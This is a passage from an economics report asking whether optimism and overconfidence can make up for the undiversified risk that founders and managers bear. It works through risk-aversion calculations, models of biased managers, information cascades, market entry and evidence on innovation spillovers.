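Bhandari and colleagues examined whether anyone should accept such swings by calculating how risk-averse a person would have to be to find self-employment and a job equally attractive. The answer depends on how far the person's spending can fall in a bad year. If help from family, friends and the government limits the fall to between 10 and 20 percent, self-employment suits people with a risk-aversion coefficient between 4 and 8, which is fairly high but matches recent studies of household saving. If spending can fall by half, the break-even coefficient is about 1, and anyone more risk-averse should prefer a job. The calculation also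 assumes that people can cover temporary losses from savings.

The published article by Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2026) concludes that uninsurable risk plays a limited role in the choice to become an entrepreneur. Horwich (2025), in *Tax data reveal rewards and risks of self-employment*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, writes that taking the risk is rational provided that people are insured against the most adverse shocks. The tax records don't measure that insurance, which may be plentiful for someone whose spouse has a steady salary but almost nonexistent for a single parent who has mortgaged the house.

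Other evidence in the 2025 revision of the working paper suggests more directly that risk keeps few people out of ordinary self-employment. If risk deterred many people, they should become more willing to start a business as they grow richer, because savings make the same risk easier to bear. But during a house-price boom, 21 extra percentage points of price growth raised homeowners' annual rate of entry, normally 2 percent, by only 0.025 percentage points. Most people who entered self-employment also had less income from savings and investments than similar people who entered later. Many of these businesses need little capital, however, so risk may still deter someone planning to open a factory.

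Some of the risk would remain even if owners could share it freely. During the recession, the incomes of established, college-educated self-employed people fell relative to the average by about 50 percent in real estate and 33 percent in construction, while those of similar employees fell by about 4 percent. So a builder who held shares in a hundred other building firms would have lost money on most of them.

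### The typical owner and the typical dollar

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies describe different owners. Suppose nine business owners earn $40,000 each and a tenth earns $540,000, while all employees earn $56,000. The typical owner earns less than an employee, as Hamilton found. The average owner earns $90,000, which is closer to what the tax records show. Most of the owners' income, 60 percent, goes to the tenth owner.

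Whether these incomes compensate for the risk depends on how risk-averse the person is. Someone with square-root utility who doesn't know which of the ten owners they will become values the gamble at about $64,300 and should leave a $56,000 job. With a risk-aversion coefficient of two, the same gamble is worth about $44,100, and the person should stay. Undiversified risk can therefore greatly reduce the value of the gamble even when the average income is high.

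But the ten owners may have known their prospects. If the tenth is a surgeon with a private practice and the others drive their own taxis, the spread in their incomes mostly reflects different skills, and sharing it would transfer money from the surgeon to the drivers. Only the part that owners can't predict is risk. Bhandari and colleagues found that growth in a person's income does little to predict its growth more than a year later, so many of the yearly swings probably are surprises. Lasting differences in the level of income are harder to interpret, and counting them all as risk will overstate what diversification could achieve.

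Founders backed by venture capital take a more extreme gamble than most self-employed people. Skill presumably matters for them too, but nobody can reliably predict which few companies will pay their founders $100 million. Undiversified risk may harm these founders most, especially if their pay stays low for years, but they are a tiny share of all business owners. Hall and Woodward's loss of 94 percent therefore shouldn't be applied to someone opening a hair salon, and the average self-employed income isn't evidence that a biotechnology founder is well paid for the risk.

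The risk-sharing claim is mainly about people who had a worthwhile idea but kept their jobs, and most of these comparisons leave them out. They probably have less savings and are more risk-averse than the people who went ahead, so undiversified risk would reduce their welfare more. We can't infer how many good firms they would have started from the fact that actual owners can bear their risks.

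## Testing whether optimism corrects for undiversified risk

The risk-sharing claim credits optimism with starting worthwhile ventures that realists turn down because they would have to bear all the risk alone.

### Taking a risk without spreading it

Suppose a safe job pays 100, in thousands of dollars, and a venture pays 400 if it succeeds and 40 if it fails. The founder's utility is minus one divided by income, which corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of two. If *p* is the chance of success, then

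average income = 400*p* + 40(1 − *p*), which is more than 100 when *p* is above 1/6;

average utility = −*p*/400 − (1 − *p*)/40, which is more than −1/100 when *p* is above 2/3.

An owner with small shares in many such ventures can judge them by their average payoff, and so accepts any chance of success above about 17 percent. A realist who must own all of one venture needs a chance above 67 percent. Ventures with chances between these two figures would be worth starting if founders could share the risk.

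If the true chance is 30 percent, the realist keeps the job, but an optimist who adds 40 percentage points believes it is 70 percent, values the venture at about 108 and starts it.

| | Safe job | Venture with one owner | Hundred founders who pool their ventures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 100 | 148 | 148 |
| Certainty equivalent at the true odds | 100 | 55 | 146 |

Average income rises by 48, but the founder ends up with a gamble worth about 55 and is about 45 worse off. As in the earlier example of the hundred firms, optimism gets the venture started but doesn't spread its risk. Pooling would both start the venture and spread the risk, because realists would join a pool that left everyone with about 148.

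This result doesn't depend on the numbers. Optimism changes a decision only when a realist with the same tastes would have kept the job, and the realist keeps it because the venture's certainty equivalent is lower than the wage. So, judged by the true probabilities, optimism can only make a founder worse off if they have no other errors and bear the whole result. Burgh and Melo show that risk aversion influences people's choices less as they become more optimistic. But founders are still risk averse when the results arrive, and one who fails has to live on 40 whatever they believed beforehand.

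Optimism can also stop founders from spreading risk. Suppose investors who know the true odds will buy any part of the venture at its average value, 148 for the whole. If the founder's effort doesn't depend on ownership, a realist sells everything for a sure 148. An optimist thinks the price is too low, keeps about 39 percent, and ends up with either 247 or 106. At the true odds, that gamble is worth about as much to the founder as a sure 128, so optimism costs the founder about 20 even though the market for sharing risk works perfectly. Cervellati, Pattitoni and Savioli, in *Cognitive Biases and Entrepreneurial Under-Diversification*, attribute this kind of overinvestment to overconfidence as well as optimism.

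#### Persisting for longer

People can also take on more risk by refusing to give up. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) models founders who explore a series of related ideas. Idea quality rises and falls at random with no upward trend, and exploring has a cost in every period. A founder who stops can use the best idea found so far, so it makes sense to stop once the current ideas have fallen far enough below it. Each founder wrongly believes that their own ideas are on an upward trend. Howes and colleagues call this overconfidence, but it is optimistic bias in the sense used here.

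Optimistic founders tolerate a larger fall before they quit, so they search longer and find better ideas on average. The gains are largest for founders who would have done well anyway. Howes and colleagues conclude that optimism raises both output and inequality among founders.

Their formulas also show the loss that comes with the extra output. In the model, founders care about their rank as well as their results, but the figures below leave out rank and assume that a realist would quit after a fall of 50.

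| Fall the founder tolerates | Average quality of the best idea | Average cost of searching | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (realist) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75 | 75 | 56 | 19 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Doubling the tolerance doubles the average discovery but quadruples the cost of searching, which leaves the founder with no net gain. Measuring only a country's discoveries would make this look like a great success, because it would leave out the cost of searching.

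### When the argument works

The general result assumes that the founder bears all the gains and losses and makes no other errors. Optimism can raise welfare if either assumption is false.

Other people may benefit from the venture, but in the 30 percent example they would have to gain more than about 45 to outweigh the founder's loss. The rise of 48 in average income doesn't count toward this, because it goes to the founder and the figure of 55 already includes it. If the people who benefited could pay the founder in advance, about 35 would be enough, because the money would help the founder most if the venture failed. A realist would then start the venture too, so this defense of optimism depends on large benefits that the founder isn't paid for.

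Suppose instead that diversified investors hire the founder for 100 and take four-fifths of any gain or loss, so the founder earns 160 on success and 88 on failure. A realistic founder now needs about a 27 percent chance of success to go ahead, while the investors want to go ahead at anything above 17 percent. If the true chance is 20 percent, going ahead gains the investors 9.6 on average and loses the founder the equivalent of 3.3. A founder who overestimates the chance by ten percentage points would accept exactly the ventures that the investors want. With an overestimate of forty points, the founder would accept even ventures with no chance of success, each of which would cost the investors 48.

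Even the bias that is best for investors is slightly too strong for the group as a whole. At a 17 percent chance, investors gain about 1 and the founder loses nearly 5. If investors took the whole risk and paid the founder a flat salary of 101, a realist would go ahead. Optimism is useful here only because investors have a reason to leave some risk with the founder, such as keeping the founder working hard.

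The founder's caution may also be a mistake. Suppose the founder has a partner with a secure income of 400, but judges the venture as though the founder had to live on its proceeds alone. For the household, failure would mean an income of 440 instead of 500, and the venture is worth starting if its chance of success is above about 27 percent. A founder who ignores the partner's income but overestimates the chance of success by 40 percentage points would start accepting at the same true chance. At a true chance of 30 percent, the venture makes the household better off by about 9. This is another version of the offsetting-error claim, and supporting it requires evidence that the founder has overlooked something.

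### A manager who decides for diversified shareholders

Shareholders in a large company can own stock in many others, but the managers who usually make its decisions "do not have a portfolio of employers," as Treynor and Black wrote in 1976. A manager may therefore turn down risks that the shareholders would like to take.

*The Positive Role of Overconfidence and Optimism in Investment Policy* (Gervais, Heaton and Odean, 2002) builds on this conflict to make the best-developed case that a bias can be useful. It defines overconfidence and optimism as this discussion does and analyzes them separately.

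In the model, a company has just enough cash for one project, which either doubles the money or loses it all, with even odds. The manager can invest at once or study the project first. The study gives an imperfect signal, after which the manager can invest or wait to learn the truth. Waiting is risky because a competitor may take the project. Each time, before deciding whether to wait, the manager learns the chance that the project will still be available. Gervais and colleagues represent risk aversion as a personal penalty, such as getting fired, that the manager suffers if the company loses everything.

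Suppose the company has $50 million, the study has gone well, and the project now has an 80 percent chance of returning $100 million. Investing immediately is worth $80 million on average. If the project has a 60 percent chance of surviving a delay, waiting gives the company a 48 percent chance of having $100 million and otherwise leaves it with its $50 million, which is worth $74 million on average. The shareholders therefore want the manager to invest. But if failure would feel to the manager like losing another $50 million, the manager values investing at only $70 million and waits.

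More generally, these shareholders want to invest after good news whenever the project's chance of surviving a delay is below 75 percent, but the cautious manager invests only when that chance is below 50 percent.

Overconfidence can correct this exactly. A manager who trusts the study too much and believes good news means an 89 percent chance of success will invest whenever the shareholders would. Gervais and colleagues prove that, for any risk-averse manager in the model, some level of overconfidence produces the shareholders' ideal policy.

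No level of optimism does so. An optimist overrates the project after good news, which helps, but also overrates it before the study. To follow the shareholders' rule after good news, this manager would have to believe that an unstudied project has a 72 percent chance of success. But anyone who puts the chance above 67 percent will invest without doing the study if the project seems likely to disappear. The table shows what the company is worth under different managers who all dislike failure equally.

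| Manager | Believed chance before the study | Believed chance after good news | Average value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 50 percent | 80 percent | $58.75 million |
| Moderately overconfident | 50 percent | 89 percent | $59.06 million |
| Completely overconfident | 50 percent | 100 percent | $58.75 million |
| Mild optimist | 67 percent | 87 percent | $59.05 million |
| Strong optimist | 80 percent | 92 percent | $55.62 million |
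| Certain of success | 100 percent | 100 percent | $50.00 million |

Mild optimism does almost as well as the right amount of overconfidence. Caution costs this company about $0.3 million, so no bias can add more than that, but the strong optimist loses more than ten times as much. A manager who is certain of success never does a study, which destroys all the value that studying projects can create. In this model, that loss is always larger than any loss caution can cause.

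Bias also affects how hard managers work. Gervais and colleagues find that when studying a project takes effort, overconfident managers study projects more because they think their studies are very informative, while optimists study them less because they already believe the project is good. The case for optimism, the bias founders are best known for, is therefore weaker than the case for overconfidence.

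#### Hiring a biased manager or paying a realist

Shareholders could also make a realist bolder by paying a bonus for success, for instance through stock options. If the manager receives nothing else, a realist needs a bonus equal to the personal cost of failure to follow the shareholders' rule. A manager who believes the chance of success after good news is 90 percent when it is 80 needs a bonus only 44 percent as large. Hiring the overconfident manager can therefore be cheaper than paying a realist to take the same risks.

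The saving can be large enough that shareholders prefer an overconfident manager with somewhat less ability. If the manager is too eager to invest, the company can raise its hurdle rate, the minimum expected return a project needs to be approved. All of this requires the company to know roughly how biased its managers are, and interviews may not reveal much because every candidate tries to sound confident.

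### Whether the manager gains too

The $59.06 million is a gain for shareholders. *Overconfidence, Compensation Contracts, and Capital Budgeting* (Gervais, Heaton and Odean, 2011) uses a later version of the model to examine what happens to the manager. When the manager's outside opportunities are fixed, the company captures the whole benefit. It pays overconfident managers less because they overvalue what it offers them, and they become worse off as their bias grows.

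Competition between employers can change this. Consider a $10 million project that has a 25 percent chance of returning $30 million and otherwise returns nothing. It is worth starting only if the manager receives good news, which raises the chance of success to 55 percent. Two identical companies compete to hire this manager and end up offering all the profit, an average of about $1.6 million, as pay. The risk-averse manager values each dollar of bonus at 70 cents and receives nothing if the project fails.

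| Manager | Believed chance after good news | Base pay | Bonus for success | Value of the contract at the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 55 percent | $1.55 million | $1.81 million | $1.55 million |
| Mildly overconfident | 70 percent | $1.67 million | $1.02 million | $1.58 million |
| Extremely overconfident | 89 percent | $0.27 million | $10.05 million | $1.21 million |

The mildly overconfident manager needs a smaller bonus to go ahead with the project, so employers can compete by offering more base pay. This manager bears less risk than the realist and is slightly better off. Here the bias helps to spread risk, because the company has to leave less of it with the manager. The extremely overconfident manager, however, prefers a very large bonus to a decent salary, so employers offer the bonus.

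Evidence on actual pay looks more like the bottom row. Humphery-Jenner, Lisic and colleagues (2016), in *Executive overconfidence and compensation structure*, found that overconfident chief executives received more of their pay in options, especially if they had more bargaining power. They conclude that companies exploit executives' excessively positive views of the company's prospects. A powerful executive could presumably have asked for a safer salary, so the link with bargaining power suggests that many wanted the options. We can't tell from this how much worse off they ended up.

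A founder who finances a firm alone has no employer to take on some of the risk in return for the founder's boldness. Founders with outside investors are more like the manager in the model, but they usually keep a large stake in a single company.

### Promotion and investment in practice

Companies may appoint biased chief executives without meaning to. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, model promotion as a contest and find that an overconfident manager is more likely than a realist to win. Promoting the manager with the best results favors people who take risks, as the 400/40 venture shows. Suppose nine managers each earn a safe 100 for the company and a tenth takes the venture with a 30 percent chance of success. The tenth comes first 30 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if all ten had an equal chance. With a 15 percent chance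 of success, the venture loses money on average, but that manager would still come first 15 percent of the time.

In Goel and Thakor's model, some overconfidence makes a risk-averse chief executive more valuable to the company, but too much makes them less valuable. The board fires chief executives at both extremes of confidence. Goel and Thakor also find that overconfidence differs from being less risk-averse, and that overconfident chief executives invest too little in producing information. In Gervais and colleagues' model, overconfident managers instead make extra effort, so whether overconfidence makes managers better informed depends on how they work.

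Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, looked for such effects among chief executives of Forbes 500 companies. They used "overconfidence" to mean overestimating the returns on one's own projects, which is optimistic bias, and identified it from executives' personal finances. Most chief executives have much of their wealth tied to their company, so those who persistently failed to reduce this exposure seemed unusually optimistic about the company.

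Companies with such chief executives tied their investment more closely to their available cash, particularly if they depended on selling shares to raise money. We would expect this from an optimist who thinks the market undervalues the company. To a chief executive who believes the shares are worth 30 percent more than their price, selling $100 of new shares seems to give away $130, so a project that turns $100 into $120 looks like a bad deal. If the company has $100 in the bank, the same project looks attractive.

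Optimism can thus lead a company with plenty of cash to invest too much and a company short of cash to invest too little. This makes optimism a poor remedy for undiversified risk, because many risky young companies depend on outside funding.

The measure of optimism is also imperfect, since an executive may hold on to options because of good private information. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* compared the measure with detailed assessments of executives and found that it was related to lower ability as well as to traits associated with overconfidence. Less able chief executives also tied investment more closely to cash. Lower ability doesn't fully explain the relation between the measure and investment, which remained after controlling for ability. But a study of how investment responds to cash can't show whether the additional projects were worth their cost.

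### Whether the bias reaches the right people

Even if optimism has the right average strength, it may affect the wrong people. The risk gap is the difference between the chances of success that a diversified owner and the actual founder would require. For the 400/40 venture, it is 50 points for a founder with no other income and 10 points for one who correctly counts a partner's secure income of 400. The table shows the true chances of success these two founders would accept if their optimism averaged 30 points but they had different amounts of it.

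| Optimism of the two founders | Founder with no other income | Founder with a partner's income |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 10 points | Above 17 percent | Above 17 percent |
| 30 and 30 points | Above 37 percent | Any venture |
| 10 and 50 points | Above 57 percent | Any venture |

Founders start the ventures that a diversified owner would choose only under the first arrangement. Under the other two, the founder without other income still turns down many of these ventures, and the founder with a partner's income accepts hopeless ones. A survey of average optimism couldn't distinguish the three arrangements. Even under the first, the founders themselves are worse off when optimism changes their decision.

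The risk gap also varies between ventures. A milder venture that pays 200 if it succeeds and 80 if it fails has the same 17 percent threshold for a diversified owner, but a realistic founder with no other income needs only a 33 percent chance of success. Forty points of optimism, which were too few to close the gap for the bolder venture, would lead a founder in the same position to accept the milder one even if it were certain to fail.

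Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, shows that strict overconfidence also has to fit the situation. An organization wants an overconfident employee if an accurate one would respond too little to new information, perhaps from attachment to the status quo. For example, the owners may want spending to rise from 20 to 80 when the news is good, while an accurate employee would only raise it from 40 to 60. An overconfident employee reads too much into the news and so changes spending more. If the employee instead spends 10 too much whatever the news, accurate beliefs are best because the disagreement with the owners doesn't depend on the information. If the employee already overreacts, the organization would prefer someone underconfident.

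Employers have some ability to match people with jobs. In Gervais and colleagues' later model, risky growth companies can offer the largest bonuses, so they attract the most overconfident managers. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* reports disproportionately many overconfident chief executives in innovative industries. Shareholders in risky companies also have the most use for a bold manager. But in the model, the managers who join these companies include the extremely overconfident, who are worse off as a result.

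Founders choose their own ventures. In the survey by Cooper and colleagues, poorly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well-prepared ones, which suggests that optimistic founders don't tend to start much better firms. Experiments described in Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions?* found that people were more likely to enter a competition if they thought they were better at the task than others, and that too many of them entered competitions that looked easy. If founders behave the same way, optimism is more likely to lead them to open another café on a crowded street than to start a risky drug company, even though undiversified risk is a much greater obstacle to starting the drug company.

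Comparisons between countries also suggest that confidence in one's abilities is more closely related to starting a business than risk tolerance is. Across 50 countries, Howes and colleagues found that the share of people who said they had the ability to start a business explained about 31 percent of the variation in entrepreneurship. In a smaller group of 33 countries, willingness to take risks explained less than 1 percent. These are only correlations, and people may be confident because they have the ability, or because they live in a place where starting a business is easy. Even if confidence does cause much of the difference, and so probably leads many people to start firms, those may not be the firms a diversified owner would have chosen.

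## Estimating the benefits to other people

A founder who leaves a safe job only because of optimism usually ends up worse off, so the risk-sharing claim depends on what everyone else gains. Other people may learn from the new firm, buy from it at lower prices or build on its inventions, but some will lose customers to it.

### What other people learn

When people can see what others do but not what they know, they may sensibly copy each other and ignore their own information, which economists call an information cascade. Suppose a new kind of shop is equally likely to be a good or a bad business, and each of many people has done private research that is right two times in three. They decide in turn whether to open one, each in a different town so that they don't compete. The first two get discouraging results and stay out. The third gets an encouraging result but infers the first two results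 from those decisions, and together they outweigh it, so the third stays out too. Later people learn nothing from the third decision, because it would have been the same whatever the research showed, so they are all in the same position as the third person. If people follow their own research when the evidence is evenly balanced, they end up copying the wrong choice one time in five, however many people there are.

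In *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, Bernardo and Welch (2001) argue that overconfident people make such groups better informed. Someone who trusts their own research too much opens the shop despite the herd, and others can then work out what the research showed. In the example, the fourth person would know of two discouraging results and one encouraging one. If their own result was also encouraging, the evidence would be balanced and they could act on it.

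Overconfident people give others information by acting on their own research, but they make more mistakes themselves. Someone who always follows their own research is wrong a third of the time, while people in the herd are wrong a fifth of the time. In Bernardo and Welch's model, entrepreneurs likewise fail more often than other people, so a group can have too many of them. The best proportion of entrepreneurs balances the information they provide against their failures. It depends on the size of the group, how overconfident the entrepreneurs are and how accurate private information is.

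A simpler calculation shows how two of these factors work. Suppose some people act first, each relying on their own research, and everyone else copies what most of them did.

| Size of group | Accuracy of each person's research | Number of independent people that gives the most correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 percent | 5 |
| 100 | 67 percent | 23 |
| 1,000 | 67 percent | 55 |
| 100 | 90 percent | 7 |

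In the second row, an average of 89 out of 100 people decide correctly, compared with 67 if everyone acts independently. The 23 independent people are wrong a third of the time, but the people who copy them are wrong only about 5 percent of the time. A larger group needs a smaller proportion of independent people because more people benefit from what each one reveals.

Optimistic bias is less useful to other people than overconfidence. A moderate optimist might open the shop after an encouraging result and stay out after a discouraging one, which would reveal as much as an overconfident person's decision. But if everyone else is rushing to open shops, the optimist will join them even after a discouraging result, so optimism can break up a herd only when the herd is too pessimistic. An extreme optimist opens the shop whatever the research shows, so other people can learn only from how the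 shop does. That takes longer, and if the shop fails, they may not be able to tell whether the idea or the owner was at fault.

According to *Overconfidence and Diversification*, independent decisions can also spread risk for someone who depends on many people's judgment. Suppose an investor backs ten managers, each of whose projects pays $10 if the manager chooses correctly and nothing otherwise. If they all follow one public forecast that is right 70 percent of the time, the investor receives $100 or nothing, for an average of $70. If they overrate their own research and follow it instead, though it is right only 65 percent of the time, the average falls to $65, but their mistakes no longer all happen together. An investor with the square-root taste for risk values the first arrangement at $49 and the second at about $64. This benefit goes to the investor, while each manager is more likely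 to be wrong than if he had followed the forecast.

### Lower prices for buyers

A firm that loses money for its owner can still help buyers by increasing supply. But when the price falls on goods people would have bought anyway, buyers gain only what sellers lose. Total welfare rises only if the additional goods are worth more than they cost to produce, including the cost of the risk producers bear.

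Just, Cao and Zilberman (2009), in *Risk, Overconfidence and Production in a Competitive Equilibrium*, model producers who decide how much to make before they know the price. Risk-averse producers make less, because a larger output exposes them to larger losses if the price is low. Just and colleagues focus on producers who underestimate how much prices vary, which is closer to overconfidence than to optimistic bias. These producers make more, which lowers the price. Buyers gain, but the producers bear more risk than they would have chosen. Just and colleagues conclude that society may benefit from some overconfidence if producers are mildly risk averse, but that very risk-averse producers may lose more than buyers gain.

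In their model, price risk costs a producer the equivalent of ½*Rσ*²*x*², where *R* measures risk aversion, *σ*² is the true variance of the price and *x* is the quantity produced. One more unit therefore benefits society if

average price > cost of making the unit + *Rσ*²*x*.

If there are so many producers that none can affect the price, realists already expand output until the cost of another unit equals its benefit to buyers. Any further output costs producers more than it benefits buyers. If there are only a few producers, each holds back output to keep the price up, so overconfidence can help by leading them to produce more.

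The table shows results for two hypothetical farms that grow the same crop at a cost of $20 a tonne. The average price would be $80 if they sold almost nothing, and it falls by $1 for every tonne they sell between them. *Rσ*² is 1 for the mildly risk-averse farmers and 3 for the very risk-averse ones. The last three columns compare each case with what would happen if the same farmers were realists.

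| Farmers | Average price, realists | Average price, overconfident farmers | Buyers' gain | Farmers' loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly risk averse, ignore price risk | $50 | $40 | $350 | $275 | $75 |
| Very risk averse, underestimate the variance by a third | $60 | $56 | $88 | $68 | $20 |
| Very risk averse, ignore price risk | $60 | $40 | $600 | $900 | −$300 |

Buyers gain most in the last case, the only one where society loses, so anyone who measured only prices would rank it best. Market pressure won't necessarily prevent that loss. Just and colleagues find that overconfident producers earn higher profits on average than realists and so may drive realists out of the market, even though the overconfident producers would be better off if they judged the risk correctly.

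Pires and Santos-Pinto (2020), in *Overconfidence and Timing of Entry*, find a similar pattern when two firms compete and one may believe its costs are low when they are high. They call this overconfidence, but it is what this report calls optimistic bias. The mistaken firm is more likely to enter the market first and commit to a large output, which leaves less room for its rival. Buyers gain, and the two firms together lose. If high costs are only slightly above low ones, the buyers' gain exceeds the firms' loss, and the mistaken firm may also profit. If the difference is large, society loses, partly because the mistaken firm makes goods that its rival could have made more cheaply.

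#### Facing down an established firm

Optimism may also help a newcomer enter a market that an established firm is trying to protect. Suppose an airline threatens a price war against anyone who enters its most profitable route. The war would cost a new airline $30 million a year, while sharing the route peacefully would earn it $20 million. A realist would withdraw soon after the war began, so the established airline has good reason to start one, and the realist never enters. An optimist who is sure that passengers will soon prefer the new airline would keep flying. If the established airline understands this, it has little to gain from a price war and may share the route. Fares would then fall, and the optimist would do better than a realist.

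Persson and Seiler (2018) model entry under uncertainty in *Entrepreneurial Optimism and Creative Destruction*, a working paper from Sweden's Research Institute of Industrial Economics (IFN). In their model, optimism weakens the effect of established firms' threats, and those firms may then compete less aggressively, which benefits the entrepreneur and buyers. In the airline example, this works only if the established airline recognizes the newcomer's optimism. Otherwise it may start the price war anyway, and passengers will get low fares only until the newcomer runs out of money.

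Persson and Seiler also report evidence that recently listed companies differ from older ones in optimism. But companies that reach the stock market have already succeeded, and they are much more likely than a new hair salon to threaten an established firm.

### Customers and workers taken from other firms

A new firm's sales overstate what it adds if its customers would otherwise have bought from someone else. Suppose a new café sells $300,000 of food and drink a year, and $240,000 of that would have gone to other cafés nearby. Ingredients and hourly staff cost half of each café's sales, so the new café has $150,000 left to cover fixed costs of $130,000, which include what the owner could have earned elsewhere. The owner gains $20,000, but the other cafés lose $120,000 in profit because they still have to pay their rent. The new café therefore makes society worse off unless its customers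 value the better coffee or shorter walk at more than $100,000 a year. Price cuts by the other cafés would not narrow this gap, because those cafés would lose whatever their customers saved.

This café would count as a success in a survey of business survival, and its owner may have been realistic. Optimism makes such entry more common when it leads people into markets that already have plenty of firms. Some of these entrants will also lose their own money.

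New firms compete for workers too. In *Can Optimism Solve the Entrepreneurial Earnings Puzzle?*, Dell'Era, Opromolla and Santos-Pinto model an economy in which people choose between a job and running a firm, and some overestimate how productive their firm will be. These optimists hire too many people and bid up wages. Higher wages make a job more attractive to realists, including some who would have run better firms than the optimists who replace them.

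Dell'Era and colleagues matched their model to Britain as far as possible. In the model, about 42 percent of people are optimists, who believe their firms will be two-thirds more productive than they turn out to be. Compared with the same economy without optimism, output is 4.6 percent lower and entrepreneurs earn 59 percent less on average, while wages are 34 percent higher. Most people are workers, so most gain from the optimists' mistake even though it lowers total output.

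The number of firms doesn't change, because every additional optimist displaces a realist. This exact balance depends on how the model distributes ability across the population. However ability is distributed, optimists start firms at a lower level of ability than realists do. The least able optimist who starts a firm is only about 60 percent as productive as the least able realist who does. The most able people run firms in either case.

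The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. Even with optimism, entrepreneurs in the model earn nine times as much as workers, whereas the difference in British survey data is about 4 percent. In a version that adds large corporations, output falls by a similar amount but workers' incomes stay the same, so the largest benefit to other people disappears. The model also leaves out inventions, extra effort and risk aversion, so optimism can only lower output in it.

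Dell'Era and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Manove in which optimists also put more of their own savings into their firms. Workers again gain and realistic entrepreneurs lose, but the additional saving can raise total output. They also cite a much smaller estimate by Bachmann and Elstner (2015), who used a survey of German businesses and found that mistaken expectations reduced welfare by at most 0.2 percent of consumption. That estimate covers how much labor and capital firms use, but not the effect of optimism on who starts a firm.

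### Persistence after setbacks

Optimism can affect other people without changing who starts a firm. In the model by Howes and colleagues, optimism doesn't change which founders start exploring, but it makes them tolerate a larger fall below their best idea before they give up.

This raises the whole distribution of discoveries, especially the top. If founders care only about the quality of what they find, the model gives the following results for the two tolerances in the earlier example.

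| Fall the founder tolerates | Median discovery | Discovery that 10 percent of founders exceed | Discovery that 1 percent exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (realist) | 35 | 115 | 230 |
| 75 (optimist) | 52 | 173 | 345 |

Optimism adds 17 to the median discovery and 115 at the top. All the founders are equally able and face the same odds, so the greater inequality comes entirely from luck.

The optimist in the earlier example made better discoveries but was about 6 worse off once the cost of searching was subtracted. Suppose that other people gain half as much from each discovery as the founder does. The optimist's average discovery is better by 25, so other people gain an additional 12.5, which exceeds the founder's loss. At a tolerance of 100, the total gain is no larger than it was with realists. Persistence helps society only if other people benefit from the discoveries and founders don't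 persist too long. Ignoring good advice to quit can cause the same loss as persisting too long.

The model also includes a negative spillover. Howes and colleagues assume that founders care about their rank, which makes them search longer than they would for the discovery alone. But one founder can rise in rank only if another falls, so the extra searching brings no overall gain in rank. If founders are mainly competing to be first, even realists may search too much, and optimism makes this worse.

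Howes and colleagues looked for the predicted link between entrepreneurship and inequality across 46 countries. Countries with a share of entrepreneurs one standard deviation above average tended to have a Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, about 0.6 standard deviations above average. Their ratio of incomes at the 90th and 10th percentiles tended to be about 0.5 standard deviations above average. The links were weaker, at about 0.5 and 0.4, in the 34 countries where the researchers could also control for national income per person and population.

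These correlations fit the model but are weak evidence for it. In an unequal country with few steady jobs, many people may work for themselves because they have no alternative. The comparison also doesn't measure discoveries, so it can't show whether countries with more entrepreneurs find better ideas or whether those ideas are worth the cost of finding them.

### Returns to innovation

The strongest reason to expect large benefits to other people is that inventors usually receive a small part of what their inventions are worth. ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026) quotes an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture about 2.2 percent of the total benefit. By that estimate, an invention that earns its maker $1 million is worth about $44 million to everyone else.

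An inventor who considers only private profit will therefore turn down many projects that would benefit society. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of earning the inventor $50 million. The average payoff is $5 million, so a realist declines. But if the $50 million is 2.2 percent of the total benefit, success is worth nearly $2.3 billion to society, and the project is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 0.4 percent. An optimist who thinks the chance is 25 percent will go ahead, which benefits almost everyone.

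The 2.2 percent figure is an average for innovations, and many new firms don't innovate. If it applied to every new firm, even extreme optimism would be easy to defend. But the owner of an ordinary café receives a much larger share of the value the café adds, or even more than it adds if most of its customers come from rivals.

#### Patents under confident chief executives

*CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2011) provides some direct evidence from large American companies between 1980 and 1994. It calls chief executives overconfident if they underestimate the chance of failure, which is optimistic bias, and identifies them by how they exercised their stock options. Its theory is that chief executives innovate to prove their ability, and that overconfident ones are more willing to do so, especially in competitive industries, where success is more convincing evidence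 of ability.

Galasso and Simcoe's sample included 627 chief executives at 290 companies, mostly in manufacturing and technology, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*. Companies with optimistic chief executives spent about 15 percent more on research and development and had 25 to 35 percent more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. That is about 9 to 17 percent more weighted patents for each dollar of research, so the extra spending does not seem to have gone mainly into hopeless projects. The relationship was stronger in competitive industries, as the theory predicts, and it remained when they allowed for lasting differences between companies.

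Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) reached similar results. As Pires and Santos-Pinto summarize them, companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation and obtained more patents and citations, but their returns were also more variable. Their greater success at innovation occurred in innovative industries. This suggests that optimism needs a real opportunity to invent something before it can lead to more inventions, and it gives little reason to expect them from an optimistic restaurant owner.

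Citations are evidence of a spillover because they suggest that later inventors built on the work. But they don't measure the spillover's monetary value, and a patent can also stop rivals from using an idea. The studies' results may partly reflect companies with promising research choosing bold leaders. As noted earlier, the option-based measure of optimism is also related to lower ability, though that would make a higher patent count more surprising.

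*When Do Firms Benefit from Overconfident CEOs?* (Kraft, Dickler and Withers, 2023) cites research linking overconfident chief executives to more innovation, and other research linking them to mergers that destroyed value and pioneering products that failed. A full estimate would have to subtract those losses from the value of the patents.

The patent studies give some support to the idea that optimism can correct managers' caution about innovation, because diversified shareholders bear most of the loss when a large company's research fails. They provide much less evidence about people who finance a first business themselves.

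### The average firm and the additional firm

Firms that exist only because of optimism may be quite different from the average new firm. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to estimate their benefits to other people by multiplying the average new firm's benefits by the number of firms that optimism creates.

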